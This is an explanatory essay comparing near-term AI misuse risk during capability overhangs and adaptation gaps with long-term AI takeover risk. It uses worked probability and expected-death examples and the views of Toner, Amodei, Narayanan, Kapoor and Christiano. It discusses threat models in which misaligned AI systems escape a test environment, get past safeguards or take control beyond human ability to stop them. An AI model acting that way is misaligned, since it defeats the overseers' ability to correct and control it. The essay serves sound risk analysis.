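# Capability overhang and near-term AI risk compared with long-term takeover risk

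## What capability overhang means and what is being compared

Capability overhang is ability that an AI system already has but that people do not yet know about, use or control. It arises because developers train modern language models on very large amounts of text rather than programming each ability. Developers, customers and outsiders then find out by trial what a model can do, which can take years after its release. Researchers disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes from periods when people do not yet understand its abilities or have defences against them, and how much comes from the possibility that AI systems will permanently take control from humans.

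GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early example. It scored much higher than earlier models on difficult tests, accepted images as well as text, and could work on much longer documents. In his newsletter *Import AI 321*, Jack Clark (2023) argued that the combination of these changes left OpenAI and its partner companies with no real idea of how much the model could do. He expected users to discover the rest over the following years, and he thought the applications shown in the first days were "comparatively dumb". If he was right, nobody knew the full range of possible misuses either. Clark had worked at OpenAI and co-founded its competitor Anthropic, so his view was informed, but it was a judgement that he had not based on measurements.

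The same issue of the newsletter describes how researchers at Stanford trained LLaMA further on examples of instructions and answers. LLaMA was a model from Facebook's laboratory whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) had leaked. The researchers generated the examples with text-davinci-003, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, for about $500, and the training cost about $100. In a blind comparison of answers, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. People who had not built LLaMA had therefore brought it to rough parity with a commercial product on that set of instructions for about $600. It is harder to say how much of this ability LLaMA already had. Clark suspected that Alpaca did well because it had learned to imitate the more expensive model, in which case some of the ability came from the training examples.

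### Three gaps

Latent capability is what a model could do with better prompting, tools or further training, but has not yet shown. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Much of that work concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The adoption gap is the difference between what AI tools can do and what people and firms do with them. The control gap is the difference between what AI systems can do and society's ability to understand, oversee and defend against them.

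Any of the three can exist without the others. Suppose that the staff of a large company use every function in their coding assistant's manual, and that the security team could catch anything the assistant might do wrong. If nobody has yet let the assistant run its own programs and try again after an error, and doing so would let it finish jobs at which it now fails, the company has only latent capability. If instead the developer has tested the assistant thoroughly and published the results, but half of the staff never open it, there is only an adoption gap. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports a real case in which 19 percent of monthly active paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise had never used its data analysis, a feature that OpenAI advertises. There is only a control gap if the assistant is good at finding security flaws in software, the developer has measured this skill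 exactly, and customers use it to the full, but the assistant finds flaws faster than software firms can repair them.

The gaps affect one another. Once someone discovers a latent capability, people can adopt it, and defenders may have to catch up. Wider adoption narrows the adoption gap but can widen the control gap, because a tool used daily at thousands of firms creates more opportunities for accidents and abuse than the same tool on a laboratory's server. Latent capability also weakens control before anyone discovers it, because regulators and security teams cannot prepare for an ability that no test has shown.

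### How the word changed its meaning

In discussions of AI, the word "overhang" first referred to hardware. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a hardware overhang in a 2012 paper on the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period of very rapid growth in machine intelligence. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines the term as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time someone develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, a great many probably do. If the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful systems stay rare.

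*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time researchers find them, computing power is cheap and plentiful, so people make many copies of the new systems, and AIs soon outnumber humans. Each copy might also run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind. The article gives this as one of two reasons why a transition from human to machine control could be sudden, the other being AI systems that improve themselves. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a fifteen-year delay in the software allows ten doublings, so a budget that would have paid for one copy at the start pays for 1,024 at the end.

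Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced more readers to hardware overhang and also described content overhang, the possibility that a machine that learned to read well could absorb centuries of written knowledge within weeks. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a later chapter, explains that more hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion. It adds that more hardware lets developers rely on brute force, so they need less understanding of what they are building. A more recent version of the argument doesn't require software to lag far behind hardware. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that if training an AI takes more computing power than running it, the end of training frees many machines, which can then run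 many copies of the AI.

Other writers have since used the term for something else. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that there is no agreed definition. When its author asked friends what the phrase meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author found this definition useless because, with good enough methods, very little hardware would be enough. The post instead proposes that a compute overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, uses a similar definition, in which leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. One reader of the forum post objected that this has little to do with Bostrom's concern, which was how fast events would move once human-level AI exists. The objection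 is fair, because running a million copies of a finished system is a different use of hardware from training a larger successor.

Compute overhang, defined broadly, is existing computing power that a new method or a lifted restriction could suddenly put to use. Unlike the three gaps, it concerns systems that do not exist yet. A country could know, use and control every AI model within its borders and still have a compute overhang, if a law kept half of its data centres out of AI training and parliament might repeal the law next year. This possibility has led to a dispute about whether pausing AI development would be safe.

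Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom used "overhang" to describe hardware that was available before the software that could exploit it. Clark's remark about GPT-4 applied the word to capabilities that a model already had but people had not yet discovered. In January 2026, OpenAI's report *Ending the Capability Overhang* changed the meaning again, defining the overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how a typical person uses them. An OpenAI essay from the same month, *AI for self empowerment* (2026), defined it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture from them at scale. These two definitions differ slightly, since a firm whose staff use AI all day and gain nothing from it has closed the first gap but not the second.

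OpenAI estimated the overhang by comparing the heaviest users of ChatGPT with typical ones, and it conceded in a footnote that this does not measure the most the tools can do. That matters when the estimate is used in an argument about danger, because even the heaviest users may not know what a model could do in a better harness, so a comparison among users cannot detect latent capability.

In OpenAI's sense the overhang is a lost benefit. Workers do not save the time they could, public services stay worse than they need be, and countries that adopt AI slowly forgo growth. The remedy is more use, which is also what OpenAI sells. The other senses make the overhang a danger, though the harm does not always come at the same moment:

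- A compute overhang does its harm when it closes, because many capable systems appear at once and institutions have no time to adjust.
- Latent capability does harm when a criminal is the one who finds it, or when a system in use exercises an ability for which its developer never tested.
- A control gap is dangerous for as long as it stays open.

A company that wants to end the capability overhang and a researcher who warns of one may therefore recommend opposite things for the same model. Rapid adoption closes an adoption gap but can make a control gap worse.

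### The control gap as a formula

Of the three gaps, the control gap bears most directly on danger, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, wrote it as a formula:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. An ability that nobody has noticed adds to C_AI(t), and because understanding is part of control, ignorance of that ability also lowers C_control(t). The formula leaves out the capacity to recover after a catastrophe, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately, although they note that the same institutions may serve both control and recovery.

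If capability grows faster than control, G grows, but the two authors caution that little follows from this. Capability and control have no agreed scale, so nobody can currently subtract one from the other to get a number, and G is conceptual shorthand. A widening gap also does not establish by itself that control is inadequate or that catastrophe will follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a common scale existed and that control sufficed whenever G was below zero. If capability rose from 10 to 20 while control rose from 30 to 35, G would rise from −20 to −15, so the gap would widen but still leave a comfortable margin. If capability and control instead stayed at 40 and 35, G would remain at 5, and the situation would be unsafe even though the gap was constant.

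The formula is therefore most useful as a list of questions: what a given system may do, what would happen if it did the wrong thing, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control can fail with AI systems well below human ability in most fields, if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. A rough substitute for measuring the gap is to measure the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. Defenders have that long to prepare.

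### Takeover, near-term harm and what "near-term" describes

Takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals come to decide what happens, and humans can no longer stop them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, similarly describes the risk that sufficiently advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity, meaning that its goals conflict with human ones, and able to overpower it. The paper distinguishes this from a takeover by humans, in which whoever controls a very powerful AI uses it to rule everyone else.

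Takeover is also narrower than what Sienicki and Sienicki call permanent human disempowerment, in which humans lose meaningful influence over the course of civilization and any realistic means of regaining it. People could reach that condition gradually, by handing one decision after another to systems with no goals of their own, and they might live in comfort afterwards. Takeover does not have to mean extinction either, since a system that governed humans might let them live.

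Near-term harm is damage, short of takeover, from AI misuse, accidents or unauthorized actions within about five years. It would include an engineered epidemic in which AI help was decisive, however many people it killed, and a coup by a small group with AI assistance. For misuse, the important quantity is uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's success at a harmful or difficult task compared with working without it. Whether harm counts as takeover depends on who ends up in charge and whether humans can still intervene. If a system broke out of its test environment and damaged a company's servers, that would be near-term harm as long as people could shut it down.

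Evidence for one kind of event is not automatically evidence for the other. Sienicki and Sienicki break a path to catastrophe into steps (a hazard, its real-world effects, their spread, the failure of intervention, the failure of recovery) and argue that support for one step is not support for the whole path. An AI system that acts without authorization is evidence about an early step toward takeover, but judging whether such a system could defeat every attempt to stop it requires separate evidence.

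The definition of takeover deliberately contains no date, because discussions of AI risk have long confused dates with other things. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that when researchers in AI ethics used the words "near-term" and "long-term", they might be referring to any of four things: capability (whether the systems at issue are today's or much more advanced ones), impact (whether the consequences fall soon or far in the future), certainty (whether the problems are well understood or speculative), or extremity (the scale of the damage). Each is a matter of degree. Some authors switched from one to another within a single pair of definitions. Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced.

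The confusion affected the debate over Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the claim, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on such AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom's real disagreement was about how important and tractable the problem was in the present. They also worried that the two labels hid the questions in between, such as whether injustice from current algorithms might become permanent, which would be a far-reaching effect of a technology already in use.

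Sorted this way, capability overhang and takeover differ less in date than the usual labels suggest. Overhang concerns capabilities that exist now, but its effects may be immediate or lasting, and latent capability is inherently uncertain. Takeover requires more advanced capabilities than most near-term harm does, its effects would be extreme, and the evidence for it is indirect. Prunkl and Whittlestone observed that authors in 2020 tended to place such capabilities far in the future. That reflected a belief about the pace of technology, which isn't part of the concept of takeover. If development is fast enough, takeover could happen within the same five years as near-term harm, and the comparison would then be between two kinds of event in one period.

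### Probability over time and three meanings of "larger risk"

Comparing the two risks requires accounting for time. The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, the chance of one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of n years without it is (1 − h)^n. The chance that the event happens within n years, called the cumulative probability, is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^n.

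Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders need three years to catch up with a new AI capability. Until they do, the chance of a major disaster is 5 percent each year, and afterwards it is zero. The chance of takeover is 1 percent each year throughout. Over the first three years, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3 percent, and the probability of takeover is 1 − 0.99^3, or 3.0 percent. The cumulative probability of disaster then stops growing, while that of takeover passes it in the sixteenth year and reaches 26 percent after thirty years. Two people could accept all these assumptions and still disagree about which event is more likely, because one was thinking of three years and the other of thirty.

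Real hazard rates change from year to year, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), where hᵢ is the rate in year i. Near-term disasters can also happen more than once, but the formula gives only the chance of at least one. The event also needs a minimum size. Small AI accidents happen every year, so a hazard rate for "an AI accident" would be close to 100 percent and uninformative.

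Calling one risk larger than another can mean that it is more likely within a given period, or that it has the greater expected loss (its probability multiplied by the damage it would do). In the example, the disaster is about 4.8 times as likely as takeover over three years, so takeover has the greater expected loss if it would be more than 4.8 times as bad. Few people who take the possibility of takeover seriously would think it less bad than that, since it would bind everyone alive and everyone born afterwards.

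"Larger" can also mean more reducible by acting now. A risk may be both likely and grave and still be a poor target for effort if nothing anyone could do today would change it. Suppose a given amount of work on defences would halve the hazard rate of the disaster to 2.5 percent, while the same amount of work on takeover would lower its hazard rate only from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The work on defences would cut the three-year probability of disaster by about 7 percentage points. The work on takeover would cut its thirty-year probability by about 0.2 points, so it would do more good only if takeover were more than about 31 times as bad as the disaster. The timing of the work also matters. In the example, a defence that is ready in the fourth year prevents nothing, while a cut in the takeover hazard from the fourth year onwards would still cover 27 of the thirty years.

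## The argument that risk is highest while defences lag

In the invented example above, a new AI capability carried a 5 percent yearly chance of disaster until defenders caught up, and none afterwards. Several writers think that real capabilities behave roughly like this. Their reasoning has four steps, though none of them sets it out in exactly this form:

1. A dangerous capability appears before society has defences against it.
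2. The capability spreads from a few leading developers to many people within months.
3. Defences catch up in the end.
4. Most of the risk from the capability therefore falls in the interval after it has spread and before the defences are ready.

### Who holds each premise

The belief that defences come late rests mostly on history. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) observes that new technologies often bring new risks and that societies usually adapt over time. In the United Kingdom, collisions between vehicles and pedestrians rose and later fell, as did the number of smokers. These declines depended largely on deliberate action. Pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. For AI, the paper describes a cycle in which a society assesses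 a risk, looks for possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they work, all of which takes time.

They use "adaptation" to mean changes outside the AI system. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff in order to steal its secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, or keep some false documents on its servers so that a thief learns less. These measures work whichever model the criminal uses.

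Capabilities spread because the cost of reproducing them falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, considers what this pattern means for policy. Toner points out that each new leading model costs more to train than its predecessors, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can monitor the most advanced systems by looking for the largest data centres. To stop novices from getting help with smallpox, however, it has to keep one level of ability out of reach permanently, and often only a couple of years separate a task that needs a world-class computing cluster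 from one that runs on a good gaming laptop. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather make good use of the adaptation buffer than try to stop a capability from spreading indefinitely. The buffer is the time before the capability becomes widely available, when everyone can already see what criminals will soon be able to do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models with published weights, similarly describes the present as a "narrow window" in which threats are still comparatively limited. Toner thinks that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard, for defenders to finish in time.

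The last step also assumes that somebody will use the capability for harm once it is available. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a reason to expect this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Killing on a very large scale has required both motive and ability, and few people have had both. Someone who could release a plague is probably a trained molecular biologist with a good career and much to lose. There are exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but none of Amodei's cases involved a contagious agent. An AI model that could guide an average person through the whole process would give the ability to people who already have the motive. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of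 people and a few years.

### Seven exposed months

Suppose, for illustration, that a capability first appears in a leading developer's model in month 0 and is widely available after 5 months. Defenders start work at once and need 12 months. The adaptation buffer is then 5 months long, and society is exposed for the remaining 7. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent in each exposed month and zero otherwise, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 6.8 percent. The monthly chance would be about 1 percent if, for instance, ten million people had access and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per month of carrying out a successful attack.

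These inputs are all hypothetical, and the result depends heavily on them. At 0.1 percent a month the total would be 0.7 percent, and at 5 percent a month it would be 30 percent.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for example by keeping the newest models private for a while. If the capability in the example spread after 8 months, 4 exposed months would remain, and the chance of a disaster would fall to 3.9 percent. The other is to forecast capabilities so that defenders can start work before they appear. Starting three months early would also lower the chance to 3.9 percent. In 2025 she thought that the warning signs were already clear for models that help novices create known pathogens, and that work on defences should begin. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that delay makes customers wait longer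 for useful products, and that outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claims about a model that few people can use.

The example is too optimistic because it treats the buffer as perfectly safe. Companies sell access to their best models, and users sometimes get around the safeguards. The buffer can also shrink after a model is public. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes improvements that need no new model, such as a better harness or more computation spent on each answer. One such method brought the small model Qwen3-4B level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. If someone publishes a technique that makes a freely available model dangerous, the capability spreads almost as soon as it appears. With no buffer, the example has 12 exposed months and an 11.4 percent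 chance of disaster.

The picture changes more when capabilities keep arriving. Let a new one appear every 6 months, each with its own 5-month buffer and its own 12 months of defensive work:

| Capability | First appears | Widely available | Defences ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 12 |
| B | Month 6 | Month 11 | Month 18 |
| C | Month 12 | Month 17 | Month 24 |

Capability B becomes widely available a month before the defences against A are ready, and C a month before those against B. From month 5 onwards, society always faces at least one capability for which it has no defence, so the period of high risk never ends. Two capabilities arrive each year, and each leaves society exposed for seven months. If each adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster for every month of exposure, the total chance is about 13 percent a year and about 75 percent over ten years. If a new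 capability arrived only every 8 months, society would have a month of relief between periods of exposure.

Two sources give reasons to take the overlapping case seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could speed up technology while human deliberation and institutional schedules stay much as they are. It compares this to the past century's technological change happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Toner writes that she would not like humanity's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, together with economic and geopolitical turmoil and the possibility of losing control of AI.

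The overlap is less certain than the table suggests, however, because the table is based on defenders starting from nothing each time. Some measures Toner lists, including broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, would help against pathogens that nobody has made yet. If such general measures cut the defensive work on each later capability from 12 months to 6, each of those capabilities would leave defenders exposed for only one month. The periods of risk would then be short and far apart, even with AI improving as fast as before.

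### Slow adoption and ordinary resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are well-known critics of the idea that AI calls for exceptional measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little productivity from electric motors until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm, since institutions and regulators want evidence that a system is reliable before they trust it with important decisions.

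If organisations adopt AI slowly, there will be time to learn from accidents while it still has only minor jobs. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that slow adoption does not protect against misuse in the same way, because attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. It also accepts that models with public weights are only months behind the best private ones, a lag that researchers have measured in several ways. Slow adoption may even lengthen the period when defences lag. The essay describes schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and an organisation that takes years to use AI well may take years to defend itself with it.

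Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because harmfulness depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore argue for countering misuse through resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training have been developed over decades, and they stop email attacks whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before anyone exploits them.

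Kapoor and Narayanan take their main historical evidence from software security. For years, automated tools have been able to find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained most, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on those tools, should need restrictions that the tools did not.

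Yet the same history includes a period of the kind the argument describes. The two authors write that when malicious programs first spread by themselves across the internet, the balance between attackers and defenders was briefly "completely upset", and fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance again, and they do not expect a smooth transition by default. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose criticism they were answering, had read their original essay the same way. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he says they consider it normal for a new technology to go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as in American meatpacking and coal mining.

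So one can regard AI as a normal technology and still accept that misuse is most dangerous while defences lag. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with those who favour strict controls mainly about the remedy. In their view, restricting access delays attackers by a few months at most, and a single advance that makes models cheaper to train could erase that delay, whereas better defences help whichever model an attacker has. Toner's position is similar, but she puts more weight on what defenders can do during a short delay.

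The forum post *AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it will follow the course of earlier technologies. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the prediction about the economy than to the argument from software security, which does not depend on slow adoption. The security argument is weaker on another point, because it draws on harms that society repaired, such as the billions of dollars' worth of damage done by computer worms. Those cases are little evidence about a period in which one attack could kill millions, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms may be permanent if they go unchecked even briefly.

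The first test, in 2026, gave a mixed result. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and patch weaknesses, and another Lawfare article from 2026 suggests that a few weeks' lead may have been all that such defenders needed. *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), by the policy group Aspen Digital, reports that Mythos and other new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Both can be true, because a company that controls its own software can write a patch quickly, but a hospital is protected only once it has installed the patch. The same capability can therefore leave different organisations exposed for very different lengths of time.

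The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes judging whether a public release exceeds acceptable risk partly by how resilient the receiving society is. By that standard, a release could be acceptable for a country with good disease monitoring but unacceptable for a neighbour without it, even though both can download the model on the same day.

### Where defences may not catch up

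Biology is the hardest case for the premise that defences eventually catch up. Amodei believes that defenders have some hope of keeping pace with attackers in computer security if they invest enough. He expects much less of biological defence, because an infectious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across large populations. Much of the damage is done before a response begins, unless it is extremely fast. For now he would rely mainly on preventing AI models from helping with biological weapons. The Lawfare article on defenders' lead time also says that vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles take a long time to prepare, and that nobody can take back a model once its weights are public.

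In the numerical example, defences that took three years to arrive would leave 31 months of exposure and a 27 percent chance of disaster. If they never arrived, the danger would stay at 1 percent a month, and the risk would not be concentrated in an interval. Preparation would be no less urgent, but a government could not plan on safety after a few difficult years.

Amodei also discusses a more extreme possibility, mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and an organism built from their mirror images might be indigestible to everything that now breaks down biological material. In the worst case, it could spread without limit and crowd out other life. According to a 2024 report, scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei believes AI much more powerful than today's might shorten that time. The science is very uncertain,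 but if the worst case is right, defences might have no chance to catch up afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. An attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and society can block those steps wherever the instructions came from. They propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. These measures are a good answer to the claim that biological defence must wait for vaccines, because restricting what people can buy is much quicker than vaccinating a population.

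Much of the reply depends on measures that do not yet work, though. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and when he wrote, no US federal rule required suppliers to screen orders. He thinks attackers lack practical skill rather than information of the kind found online, and he worries that a model could supply some of that skill by solving problems with a user over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer. If models can do that, one of the barriers on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely becomes weaker, although attackers would still need materials and equipment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives neither side grounds for confidence, describing current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested" and the balance between offensive and defensive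 AI as uncertain.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that even if AI makes an attack possible, the people who would gain most from its help may not want to carry one out. A biological attack might infect the attacker and cannot easily target particular people, and a project lasting months demands more patience than most disturbed individuals have. He still thinks this is weak protection, because motives change, organised terrorists have shown great patience, and one success would be enough.

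His reply is strongest when the exposure is long. If every attacker in the example needed three months to prepare after gaining access, disasters would be possible in only 4 of the 7 exposed months, and the chance of one would fall from 6.8 to 3.9 percent. An attacker who needed eight months would be too late. These delays would matter little if the defences took many years, so reluctance and slow preparation offer the least protection in biology, where Amodei thinks defence is hardest.

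### The interval and takeover

Even if all four steps are correct, they imply only that the risk of misuse from a given capability is higher between months 5 and 12 than before or after. Someone could accept this and the 6.8 percent figure and, without contradiction, put the chance of takeover during the same seven months at 0.01 percent or at 20 percent. Whether misuse or takeover matters more also depends on how bad each would be.

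Toner says that her argument is not about takeover. Societies have long experience of new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, and adaptation buffers are a variation on the usual response. Nobody has experience with machines smarter and more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

The two risks also differ in timing. The danger of misuse rises as a capability spreads, because more people might abuse it. Takeover does not require anyone outside the developer to have access. A system with its own goals could be most dangerous while it is the most advanced in the world and only its developer runs it, which is the period the interval argument treats as safe. And defences can catch up only if people are still able to build them.

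People who accept much of the interval argument disagree about takeover. Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably produce AI systems that seek power, but he considers it plausible that some very capable system will develop coherent and destructive behaviour for reasons no one foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

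## The argument that takeover outweighs near-term harm

People who put takeover first usually begin with how bad it would be. Survivors of a near-term disaster that killed millions could work out what had gone wrong and rebuild, but after a takeover nobody could correct the mistake. Carlsmith, in *video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*, a talk from his time at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes an existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and everything the human species might do with it.

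The forum post *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) gives three reasons why a superintelligent system, one far better than humans at almost everything, would be so dangerous. It could kill or impoverish billions of people quickly, it could be very different from earlier systems, and nobody could easily alter it once it had spread. The post argues that these dangers combined are worse than the sum of their parts, because the slow trial and error that made cars and cigarettes less deadly fails if lessons from earlier systems don't apply and the first serious mistake leaves no chance to try again.

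People who fear an AI takeover disagree about how many people it would kill. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in an interview with Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. Others expect many deaths but not necessarily everyone's, so eight billion is an upper limit on the death toll.

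### Counting expected deaths

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a near-term disaster that would kill one million people has a 1 percent chance of happening in each of the next three years. The chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.99^3, or 2.97 percent, so the expected loss is about 29,700 deaths. Suppose also that takeover has a 5 percent chance of happening within thirty years. If it killed all eight billion people alive, the expected loss would be 400 million deaths.

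If the annual risk of takeover is constant, it is about 0.17 percent, and the probability of takeover in the first three years is only about 0.5 percent. The disaster is almost six times as likely in that period. Over the full thirty years, though, the expected loss from takeover is about 13,500 times as large as that from the disaster, because takeover would kill about 8,000 times as many people and is 1.7 times as likely. The disaster would have the greater expected loss only if the probability of takeover were below about 0.0004 percent, or one in 270,000.

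Changing the inputs shows how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Expected deaths from disaster | Expected deaths from takeover | Takeover probability at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,700 | 400 million | 0.0004% |
| Disaster risk lasts thirty years | 260,000 | 400 million | 0.003% |
| Disaster kills 100 million | 3 million | 400 million | 0.04% |
| Takeover kills one person in 100 | 29,700 | 4 million | 0.04% |
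| Disaster has a 5% yearly chance and kills 100 million; takeover kills one person in 100 | 14.3 million | 4 million | 18% |

The result holds under any single change in the table, including the fairest one, which gives both risks the same thirty years. Timing has little effect. Even someone who counted a death thirty years from now as a tenth of a death today would put the loss from takeover at 40 million or more. But in the last row the disaster has the greater expected loss. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether systems that had taken control would let people live. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the claim of extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

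A count of deaths also leaves out much of what people fear about takeover. If AI systems ruled humanity without killing anyone, the count would be zero, yet most people would regard the loss of self-government as terrible. The count also excludes people who are not yet born. Including them adds little to the loss from a disaster from which the population recovers, but it could multiply the loss from a takeover that ends or permanently restricts the human future.

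### When tiny probabilities decide

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) state the general principle that preventing an existential catastrophe can be extremely valuable even if the catastrophe is unlikely, because a very low probability of a large enough loss is still a large expected loss.

This principle also supports conclusions that almost nobody accepts. Suppose a stranger threatens to end the world by magic unless the government pays him. Even if an official were 99.9996 percent certain that the stranger was lying, the figures above would still give an expected loss larger than the disaster's, and the official may be unable to claim that much certainty. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If the loss includes 8 trillion future people, one chance in 270 million is enough to outweigh the disaster, and no evidence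 could distinguish one in 270 million from zero. Research intended to prevent takeover might also, with some tiny probability, cause it by teaching developers how to build more capable systems, so the calculation does not even show whether the research is worth doing.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that every frightening story has a probability above 0.0004 percent. It is much weaker against someone who has reasons to believe that the probability of takeover is 5 percent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century. People buy fire insurance against much smaller chances. The weakness of a 5 percent estimate is that nobody has measured the probability. Nobody has measured the 1 percent yearly chance of disaster either, but past attacks and laboratory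 trials provide some evidence about it. Takeover has never happened, so an estimate of its probability can only be as good as the account of how it would happen.

### Takeover within three years

In the example, the disaster comes soon and the risk of takeover is spread over decades. Paul Christiano disputes that timetable. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what its developers intend. Since September 2026 he has sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on its committee overseeing safety at OpenAI. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three nights from 9 November, speaking for himself rather than the board.

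In the transcript he published with Wiblin, Christiano says his most important sentence is that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing goals would run the Earth as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He expects much of the risk to come later in the three years but sees a meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. The following night he said "six to 18 months", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), so the shorter period is approximate.

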